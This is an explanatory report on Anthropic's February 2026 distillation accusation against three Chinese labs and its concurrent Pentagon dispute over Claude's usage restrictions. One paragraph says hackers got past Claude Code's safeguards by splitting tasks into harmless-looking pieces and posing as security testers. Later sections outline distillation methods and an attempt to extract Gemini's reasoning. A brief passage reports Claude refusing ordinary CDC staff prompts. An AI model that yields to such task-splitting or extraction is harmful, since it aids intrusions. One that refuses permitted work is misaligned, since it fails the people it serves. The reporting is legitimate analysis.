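# Anthropic's distillation accusation and its Pentagon dispute in the same week of February 2026

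## Where did Anthropic stand with Washington and China before 23 February 2026?

On 23 February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its model, Claude, through fake accounts. The same day, news broke that the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, had summoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a meeting about the military's use of Claude. Four days later the US government moved to blacklist Anthropic. Both disputes had been building for months. Anthropic was among the American AI companies most openly opposed to China's AI ambitions, and it also had the worst relationship with the Trump administration.

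### Claude on classified networks

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic later sued the government, and its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says the company was founded on the principle that the most capable AI systems should also be the safest. Anthropic first released Claude in March 2023. Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, with access to other software, carry out tasks on its own.

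Claude reached the US military through other companies. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir, whose data-analysis software is common across the defence and intelligence agencies, and with Amazon's cloud business. Axios reported in *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) that the companies planned to offer Claude inside a Palantir system running on Amazon's servers and rated Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's grade for secret data. The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic then built Claude Gov, a family of models that refuse fewer requests from national security customers. The Pentagon has had it since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August 2026 ruling that sets out the undisputed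 facts.

Claude was already in use on classified networks through Palantir by July 2025, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to leading American AI companies. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes, with a ceiling of $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI got the same ceiling. News reports often confuse the two arrangements and say that Claude's classified access came from a "$200 million contract". If the Pentagon had only cancelled the agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million and kept its access through Palantir. A ban that extended to the Pentagon's contractors would end that access too.

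The Pentagon had reason to hesitate because Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems in February 2026 (Axios, *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

### Two things called "guardrails"

Officials and reporters use "guardrails" to mean both usage restrictions and model safeguards. Usage restrictions are contract terms in which the customer promises not to use Claude for certain purposes. Model safeguards are part of the software. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and on its commercial service it also runs filters that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene.

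Claude may still answer a customer who breaks a usage restriction. The court found that on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, cannot alter or shut down the model, and has no technical means of enforcing its policy. One monitoring tool runs on Claude Gov, but it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. Safeguards can also block a customer who has followed the restrictions. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some staff prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

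Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which kill without human oversight. The dispute later centered on these two exceptions. *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand* (Gioino, 2026) reported a broader ban on "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, but the judge's statement of undisputed facts lists no such ban. The Pentagon did not object to the two exceptions at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

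Once the dispute started, officials tended to conflate the two meanings. One official quoted in Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) objected both to negotiating individual uses with Anthropic and to the prospect of Claude unexpectedly blocking an application. A new contract would settle only the first complaint, because the second concerns how the model behaves.

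### Quarrels with the White House

The administration distrusted Anthropic before the Pentagon talks began, mainly over regulation. In May 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a bill that would have stopped US states from passing their own AI laws. It also backed AI bills in several states while the White House was trying to avoid a patchwork of state laws. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller, similar dispute in September 2025, when Anthropic turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement because they wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens.

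Anthropic's hiring worsened its relations with the Trump administration. Soon after Trump returned to office, the company hired several officials from Joe Biden's administration, according to *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use the company's AI tech*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. One was Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and became Anthropic's head of national security. The company also criticised Trump's proposals to let more advanced AI chips go to China.

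The argument became public in October 2025, when David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) quoted him as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gotten its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of talking up the dangers of AI to win rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

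The charge of regulatory capture is hard to prove or refute, since a company that sincerely fears AI and one that wants to burden its competitors would ask for many of the same laws. Anthropic has repeatedly turned away business, in the law-enforcement case and on a larger scale in China, which counts against the charge. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Jack Clark, the co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas. A week later, Amodei (2025) made a point of agreeing with Vice President JD Vance in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. In early 2026 the company added Chris Liddell, an official from Trump's first White House, to its board.

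### The demand for all lawful uses

The demand behind the Pentagon dispute dates from the autumn of 2025, although the dispute itself is usually dated to January 2026. Anthropic was negotiating that autumn to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new internal AI platform. The department told it to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", under which only the law limits what the military does with a model. Anthropic told the court that by the end of 2025 the department had extended the demand from that platform to every present and future deployment of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions.

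Amodei argued for both exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, with whom he traded draft contract language from December. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes it possible to gather and analyse data about Americans in ways lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law, so a promise to stay within the law protects less than it seems to. The Pentagon replied that it gives only lawful orders and that the legal responsibility is its own. Officials also saw a wide grey area around both exceptions and thought it unworkable to settle each doubtful case with a vendor.

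I think those doubtful cases were central to the dispute. An exchange in early December shows how badly the two sides had begun to misunderstand each other.

*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration say Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every draft contract had allowed missile defence. Michael later gave the court a similar account under his own name, saying that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call in real time for an exception. No neutral account of the conversation has come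 out.

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand policy for all suppliers. His AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until early July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Three days later he said in a speech that the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars", which Albergotti read as a jab at Anthropic. The other three companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had all lifted their ordinary restrictions for the military's unclassified work. By mid-February one of them had also accepted the "any lawful use" standard for classified work, and Gioino identifies it as xAI.

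### The inquiry after the Maduro raid

In early January, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said Claude was used during the operation as well as in the preparations, but Axios could not determine what it did. Albergotti writes that officials monitoring the raid had Claude on their screens, and he thinks it played no meaningful part.

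The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval because people had been shot. The Palantir executive, in this account, was alarmed and told the Pentagon. Officials gave Fox News the same account for *Maduro raid questions trigger Pentagon review*, and denied that the two exceptions were at the centre of the dispute. Anthropic called the account false. It said that it had never discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, and that its talks with partners had not gone beyond "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

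These versions differ less than they seem to. Albergotti's sources place the exchange in a regular check-in between the two companies, and Anthropic's denial does not rule out a conversation that touched on the raid. The disagreement is about tone, and the evidence on tone is one Palantir executive's impression, relayed by anonymous officials. The lawsuit added little to that evidence. Michael's declaration describes a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, evidently in the same episode. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the morality of the operation or something else. Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that Anthropic had no objection to it.

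Even so, the inquiry seems to have changed how the Pentagon saw its position. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael said on a podcast in March that he had wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. He had also warned Hegseth that the military depended on one supplier with no alternative. He was worried about a model safeguard, while the contract talks were about usage restrictions. The raid gave officials a reason to treat a disagreement over terms as a danger to troops, but it cannot have caused the demand for all lawful uses, which was already months old.

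By 16 February the Pentagon had confirmed that it was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic, and an official had told Axios that Hegseth was close to declaring the company a supply chain risk. That designation means a supplier has been found to endanger national security, and it bars the supplier's products from covered defence work. Congress wrote the law behind the designation with sabotage by adversaries in mind, and Anthropic knew of no earlier use of it against an American company.

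### The record with China

Anthropic has never offered Claude commercially in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary in another country. Early that month, Anthropic stopped selling to any business majority-owned by companies from China or other countries where it does not offer Claude, wherever the business operates. The two main reasons it gave were that such companies might have to serve Chinese military and intelligence agencies, and that they might use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

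Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, a developer might send Claude 100,000 programming problems, save the answers, and train its own weaker model on the problems and answers until that model solved similar problems much as Claude does.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The quarrel is over doing it to someone else's model without permission, which Anthropic's terms forbid when the aim is a competing product. Anthropic counts such copying in exchges

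 anges, an exchange being one prompt sent to Claude together with its reply. The filters that Anthropic runs around Claude do not pass to the copy, and Claude's habit of refusing dangerous requests passes only so far as the saved answers happen to contain refusals. Model safeguards can therefore disappear in copying. Usage restrictions never enter into it, because the copier has signed no contract for the new model.

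In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It judged with high confidence that the hackers were working for the Chinese state, and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and posing as a security firm running tests. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for anyone else to check its attribution.

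Anthropic disagreed with the White House over export controls, the US rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic's response to the administration's July 2025 plan, praised much of the plan and called strict controls a crucial next step. But in December the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

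Anthropic had also begun to use its China record to defend itself at home. In his October answer to Sacks, Amodei cited the ban on Chinese-controlled companies and the revenue it cost as evidence of the company's commitment to American leadership. On 2 December, Chhabra gave a Senate subcommittee a statement titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). At a meeting two days later, according to Michael, Anthropic told the Pentagon to phone if it needed exceptions.

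## What happened between 23 and 27 February, and in what order?

By the last week of February, the demand that Anthropic accept all lawful uses was months old, and for about a week officials had been threatening in the press to blacklist the company. On Monday 23 February, news emerged that Hegseth was stepping in himself. By Friday night, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and OpenAI had an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks.

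The times below are US Eastern, five hours behind UTC. "By" before a time means the news came out at or before that time.

| Date | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 23 Feb | by 9:54 a.m. | News of Hegseth's summons to Amodei is public |
| Mon 23 Feb | by 1:00 p.m. | Anthropic's disclosure is public |
| Tue 24 Feb | morning | Hegseth meets Amodei and delivers the ultimatum |
| Tue 24 Feb | by 3:06 p.m. | News of the Friday deadline is public |
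| Thu 26 Feb | – | Amodei publishes his refusal |
| Fri 27 Feb | 3:47 p.m. | Trump orders all agencies to stop using Claude |
| Fri 27 Feb | 5:01 p.m. | The ultimatum expires |
| Fri 27 Feb | 5:14 p.m. | Hegseth announces the supply chain risk designation |
| Fri 27 Feb | night | OpenAI announces its agreement with the Pentagon |
| Wed 4 March | 8:48 p.m. | Hegseth sends Anthropic the formal letter, dated 3 March |

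### Monday: the summons and the disclosure

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the story of the summons. A follow-up that credits Axios, poweredbyai.app's *Defense Secretary summons Anthropic's Amodei over military use of Claude* (2026), is stamped 8:24 p.m. IST. If IST means Indian time, that was 9:54 a.m. in Washington, so Axios had published before then. A senior Pentagon official also confirmed the meeting to Bloomberg Law, whose *Anthropic's CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) is an updated story stamped 11:38 a.m. (16:38 UTC).

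Anthropic's disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), named the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It shows the date but not the time. The earliest report with a known time is Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026), timestamped 1:00 p.m. (18:00 UTC), about three hours after the follow-up to Axios.

These timestamps show only that each piece of news was out by a given time. The Axios report probably came first and Anthropic's post second. The reverse is possible, but an accusation of that size would probably not have gone unreported for three hours on a morning when reporters were already writing about the company. Anthropic knew about the Axios story before it ran, since one of its spokespeople had commented for it.

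Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the talks were productive, while defence officials said there had been no progress and that negotiations were close to breaking down. "This is not a friendly meeting," a senior official said. Anthropic later cited the interview in its complaint as confirmation that the Pentagon had meant to intimidate it rather than settle anything. That reads a lot into the quotation, since the official went on to demand an answer, saying in cruder words that it was time for Anthropic to make up its mind.

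Anthropic published its distillation accusation on Monday 23 February, a day before Hegseth delivered his ultimatum in person, so the accusation cannot have been a reply to it. A defence official told Axios beforehand that Hegseth would in effect be presenting an ultimatum, but the deadline became public only on Tuesday. When it published the accusation, Anthropic already had every reason to expect trouble. The demand behind the ultimatum dated from the autumn, and Axios had reported on 15 February that the Pentagon was considering a break with Anthropic over it. *US Defense Secretary Hegseth summons Anthropic CEO for tough talks* (Christy, 2026) also cites an earlier Reuters report that the Pentagon was pushing several big AI companies, including OpenAI, to offer their tools on classified networks without many of their standard restrictions.

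### Tuesday: the meeting and the ultimatum

Hegseth brought five senior officials, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. They were his deputy, Steve Feinberg; Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations; Michael Duffy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; the chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell; and the general counsel, Earl Matthews. A week later, Duffy's office joined in recommending the designation. Amodei's side included Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who later described the meeting in a court declaration.

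The government did not dispute Heck's description, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on it. In her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none had ever raised such concerns, and no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to tampering, although tampering is the danger a supply chain risk designation is meant to address.

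Hegseth also raised the inquiry that Anthropic had supposedly made to Palantir after the Maduro raid. According to Axios, Amodei denied it and said that the company's red lines had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work or caused problems for anyone in the field. Accounts of the meeting's tone differed but did not contradict each other. A senior defence official called it "not warm and fuzzy at all", while another source said that it stayed cordial and nobody raised their voice. *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (Klepper, O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) cites a source who also called it cordial and said that Amodei did not budge on the two exceptions.

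At the end of the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday to agree to all lawful uses. The court's order gives the deadline as 5:00 p.m. A senior Pentagon official quoted by NBC News said the company had "until 5:01pm" to "get on board", and Anthropic repeated the quote in its complaint. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) also gives the time as 5:01 p.m.

The Associated Press had published a report by Klepper and his colleagues by 3:06 that afternoon, so Anthropic had to consider its answer with the press watching. That evening Albergotti published his account of the December dispute over hypersonic missiles. By Wednesday NBC News had reported Anthropic's reply that the military could use its systems for missile defence.

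### Why critics called the threats contradictory

Hegseth threatened two things if Anthropic refused. The first was to designate the company a supply chain risk. According to Axios, companies that work with the Pentagon would then have to certify that they did not use Claude in that work. Heck described a broader threat, which would cut Anthropic off from the department, anyone affiliated with it and every other federal agency.

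The second was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept particular contracts and put them ahead of other business. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. According to Heck, Hegseth spoke of making Anthropic provide its services without the usage restrictions, which would mean imposing different contract terms. But the senior official who spoke to Axios wanted to force the company to adapt the model, without any safeguards, which could mean making Anthropic's engineers retrain Claude. A defence consultant told Axios that Anthropic could fight such an order in court by arguing that the Act speeds up production of goods already on the market, whereas the Pentagon was asking for custom-built software.

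Two days later, Amodei objected that one threat treated Anthropic as a security risk while the other treated Claude as essential to national security. In August, the district judge, Rita Lin, made the same point and reasoned that Hegseth would not have proposed to make the military depend on Anthropic's model if he had really feared that the company would sabotage it.

The two threats can be read as consistent. An official who feared, as Michael did, that the military depended heavily on a supplier it distrusted might want to compel that supplier now and replace it later. Whether the threats were consistent also depends on how Hegseth phrased them. Heck remembered them as alternatives, which would make them two ways of raising the pressure, but the official quoted by NBC News said that Hegseth would do both.

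The trouble with this defence is that the law on supply chain risk is aimed at sabotage, and a vendor that insists on its contract terms has not sabotaged anything. Someone who believed Anthropic might plant a hidden fault in Claude would have no reason to force the company to supply more of it. But the legal question is still unsettled. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington held in September, in a parallel case, that Hegseth had acted reasonably in finding a supply chain risk.

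### Thursday: Amodei's refusal

Amodei (2026) answered publicly the day before the deadline, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that if the Pentagon preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help with the change and keep Claude available in the meantime.

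His reasons for the two exceptions differed. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but thought that using it on the American public was incompatible with democratic values. As an example of the gaps in existing law he had described to Michael, he pointed out that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and in the past nobody had the staff to combine them all. A capable AI can automatically assemble them into a full picture of a person's life, for millions of people.

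He still objected to fully autonomous weapons for the reason he had given in his emails, that the technology was not yet reliable enough. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make AI systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

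The next day, Semafor published an analysis that called Anthropic's predicament a self-inflicted wound. It argued that domestic surveillance by the Pentagon is already illegal, so a contract for all lawful uses would have ruled it out. On weapons, it argued that a warning about what Claude could not yet do belonged in something like the user manual that comes with a fighter jet.

The first argument does not address Amodei's example, because buying commercial records is lawful and he was worried about what the law permits. The second is stronger, because Amodei himself said the problem with weapons was reliability, and armed forces are used to judging the reliability of what they buy. But a manual is only advisory, and Anthropic wanted a term that the Pentagon could not set aside on its own judgement. The Pentagon was refusing to give any vendor such a term.

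Amodei also cited Anthropic's record against China, as he had in his answer to Sacks, and said the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He did not mention the distillation campaigns that Anthropic had made public three days earlier.

### Friday: two posts and a rival's agreement

At 3:47 p.m., 74 minutes before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". The Pentagon and other agencies that used Claude would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. He did not mention a supply chain risk or the Defense Production Act.

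Hegseth announced the designation on X at 5:14 p.m. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He wrote that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply chain risk and that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from buying Claude to write its advertisements. The court later found nothing in the law behind the designation that would allow a ban on business unrelated to national security systems.

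Hegseth did not invoke the Defense Production Act, but he wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. The Pentagon was therefore declaring Claude a danger and requiring Anthropic to supply it in the same post. Anthropic's complaint cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used the company's tools in a major air attack on Iran within hours of the two posts.

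Civilian agencies began dropping Anthropic the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, removed Claude from its shared AI platform. At 6:21 p.m. one of its senior officials announced the end of the contract that had offered Claude to all three branches of government. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

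That night Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that his company had agreed with the Pentagon to deploy ChatGPT on classified networks. The talks had been under way since at least Tuesday, when Axios reported that the Pentagon was speeding up its conversations with OpenAI and Google about classified work. One of Axios's sources saw Google's model, Gemini, as a potential replacement for Claude.

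Altman said that OpenAI also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the agreement included these principles. The Pentagon appeared to have given OpenAI within hours what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, but the terms may have differed, because Altman wrote that the department "reflects them in law and policy". If the agreement only restates existing legal limits, it allows all lawful uses and the Pentagon conceded nothing. Anthropic wanted its exceptions to apply even where the law did not prohibit those uses.

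The companies also relied on different protections. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI had been comfortable accepting all lawful uses on GenAI.mil because so many safeguards were already built into its models. Semafor's analysis suggested that Anthropic could have done the same, since the Pentagon did not seem to mind model safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with officials' earlier complaints about Claude unexpectedly blocking an application, and with one official's talk of forcing Anthropic to supply a version with no safeguards. Perhaps officials objected more to Anthropic's safeguards than to safeguards in general.

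In a message to employees that evening, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about the deal as lies. The message leaked on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. He added that OpenAI had since described the announcement of its deal as confusing.

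### The letter of 4 March

Hegseth announced his decision on 27 February and called it final, but the formal steps came afterwards. Before excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure will do, and notify Congress. Michael's four-page memorandum setting out the risk is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March.

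Negotiations continued anyway. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received a two-page letter from Hegseth, dated the day before, which confirmed the designation but did not explain what the risk was. When Michael sent his email, his department had already formally designated Anthropic, partly on the basis of his memorandum, in which he had called the company a hostile party. The court found the email difficult to reconcile with that memorandum.

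The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying, directly or as a subcontractor, the Pentagon's "covered systems", which are sensitive information systems used for national security. In his statement of 5 March, Amodei told customers that the letter applied only to their use of Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department, and that the vast majority of them were unaffected. That was a fair reading of the letter, but on the same day the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and to write the prohibition into every current and future contract with the defence industry. Anthropic sued four days later.

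## What did Anthropic accuse the Chinese labs of, and how good is the evidence?

On the Monday of that week, Anthropic accused three commercial rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to improve their own models. It said this broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions. The disclosure did not mention the Pentagon. The next day, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic was alleging a violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic cited no law, and its charge amounts to breach of contract.

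| Company | Exchanges | Share | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Multi-step coding tasks, use of software tools |

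(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

DeepSeek is the best known of the three labs. Its R1 model alarmed Washington in January 2025 because it seemed to match OpenAI's reasoning models at a fraction of the cost. But DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the alleged exchanges. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI suggested that Anthropic listed DeepSeek first because Americans know the name.

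The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might get through in a few weeks. But usage varied widely. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which must therefore have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

Some requests went beyond collecting answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, which is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a problem, receives a score and adjusts. It also asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. DeepSeek also asked for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic thinks was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored subjects. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

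### Access through resellers

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that hold large numbers of accounts and resell access to them. If Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The networks used both Anthropic's programming interface, or API, and outside cloud platforms. Anthropic says fraudsters most often got accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups.

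Because resellers mix distillation traffic with other customers' requests, Anthropic had to decide which exchanges belonged to a distillation campaign, and it has not published the rule it used. Its count of 16 million exchanges could therefore include some innocent traffic. It could also be too low. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the model's developer. CNAS thinks the true volume across American providers is probably far larger than the companies have reported.

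### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using request metadata (the technical information sent with a prompt), matching IP addresses and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The evidence differs by company. For DeepSeek, Anthropic described accounts that sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and said the metadata led to specific researchers. For Moonshot, it said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it cited metadata and infrastructure, and said the timing of the traffic matched the company's public product roadmap.

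Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is weak evidence on its own, since many honest customers also switch to a new model on the day it comes out. It is stronger when combined with the match to the roadmap and the repetition of the prompts. Anthropic gave one example, an ordinary instruction to act as an expert data analyst, and said that variations of such a prompt had arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

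Anthropic is in a good position to know that this traffic existed, because it passed through Anthropic's own systems. Outsiders have to rely more on Anthropic's word for who sent it and why. Anthropic published no logs, IP addresses or account records, and it did not date the campaigns or name the Claude model that MiniMax switched to. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". There are good reasons to withhold such material, since publishing it would show resellers how to avoid detection and might expose other customers. But Anthropic ended the post by saying it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", and what it published was mostly conclusions. Security researchers had made much the same complaint about its report on Chinese hackers three months earlier.

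The purpose of the traffic is harder to establish than its origin. One topic Latent Space listed for a discussion with Lambert and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka was why API traffic "cannot easily reveal training intent". Engineers at a Chinese AI company might use Claude to write software or as a comparison for their own model, and some of that would look like coding traffic too. That could explain some of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges. But requests to grade thousands of answers, or to write out the reasoning behind them, are hard to explain except as a way to collect training material.

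### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

Anthropic was the third big American developer to report distillation that month. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers, and admitted in effect that its attempts to block the practice had not ended it.

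The memo supports Anthropic's account of how the copying works and strengthens the case against DeepSeek, the lab for which Anthropic reported the smallest figures. But OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, and the two accounts may not be fully independent, since Anthropic says it drew on what industry partners had seen.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out the same day and was more cautious. It described one campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's model Gemini. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. The prompts told Gemini to keep its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's question, apparently so that someone could copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

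Google blamed researchers and private firms around the world, without naming any company or singling out China. CNAS acknowledges this early in its study but later writes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all attributed campaigns to particular Chinese entities, which overstates what Google claimed. Google's report is good evidence that people try to distil leading models on a large scale, but it contains nothing about the three companies Anthropic accused.

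In April, Helen Toner told senators there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, called Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three. The White House's science office made a similar finding the day after she testified.

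### How much could Claude's answers improve a model?

The three companies could get training material through distillation, but not the model itself. Claude's abilities are stored in its weights, a file of numbers that Toner thinks probably runs to several terabytes for a leading model, and nobody has accused the companies of stealing that file.

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then fine-tunes it to imitate good worked answers, and finally uses reinforcement learning. Claude's answers are most useful for fine-tuning, but they can also help to clean data for the first stage and to score the model's attempts in the last.

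Lambert estimated the volume in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. He put the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. His own team had fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would be reasonable. So he concluded that the two companies had enough data to improve their models meaningfully.

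He may have been slightly too quick to dismiss DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. By his own assumption, they would come to 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1's abilities into a smaller model. But grading an answer probably takes far fewer tokens than a long coding task, and DeepSeek's exchanges were split among several purposes, so the real figure is likely to be well below that.

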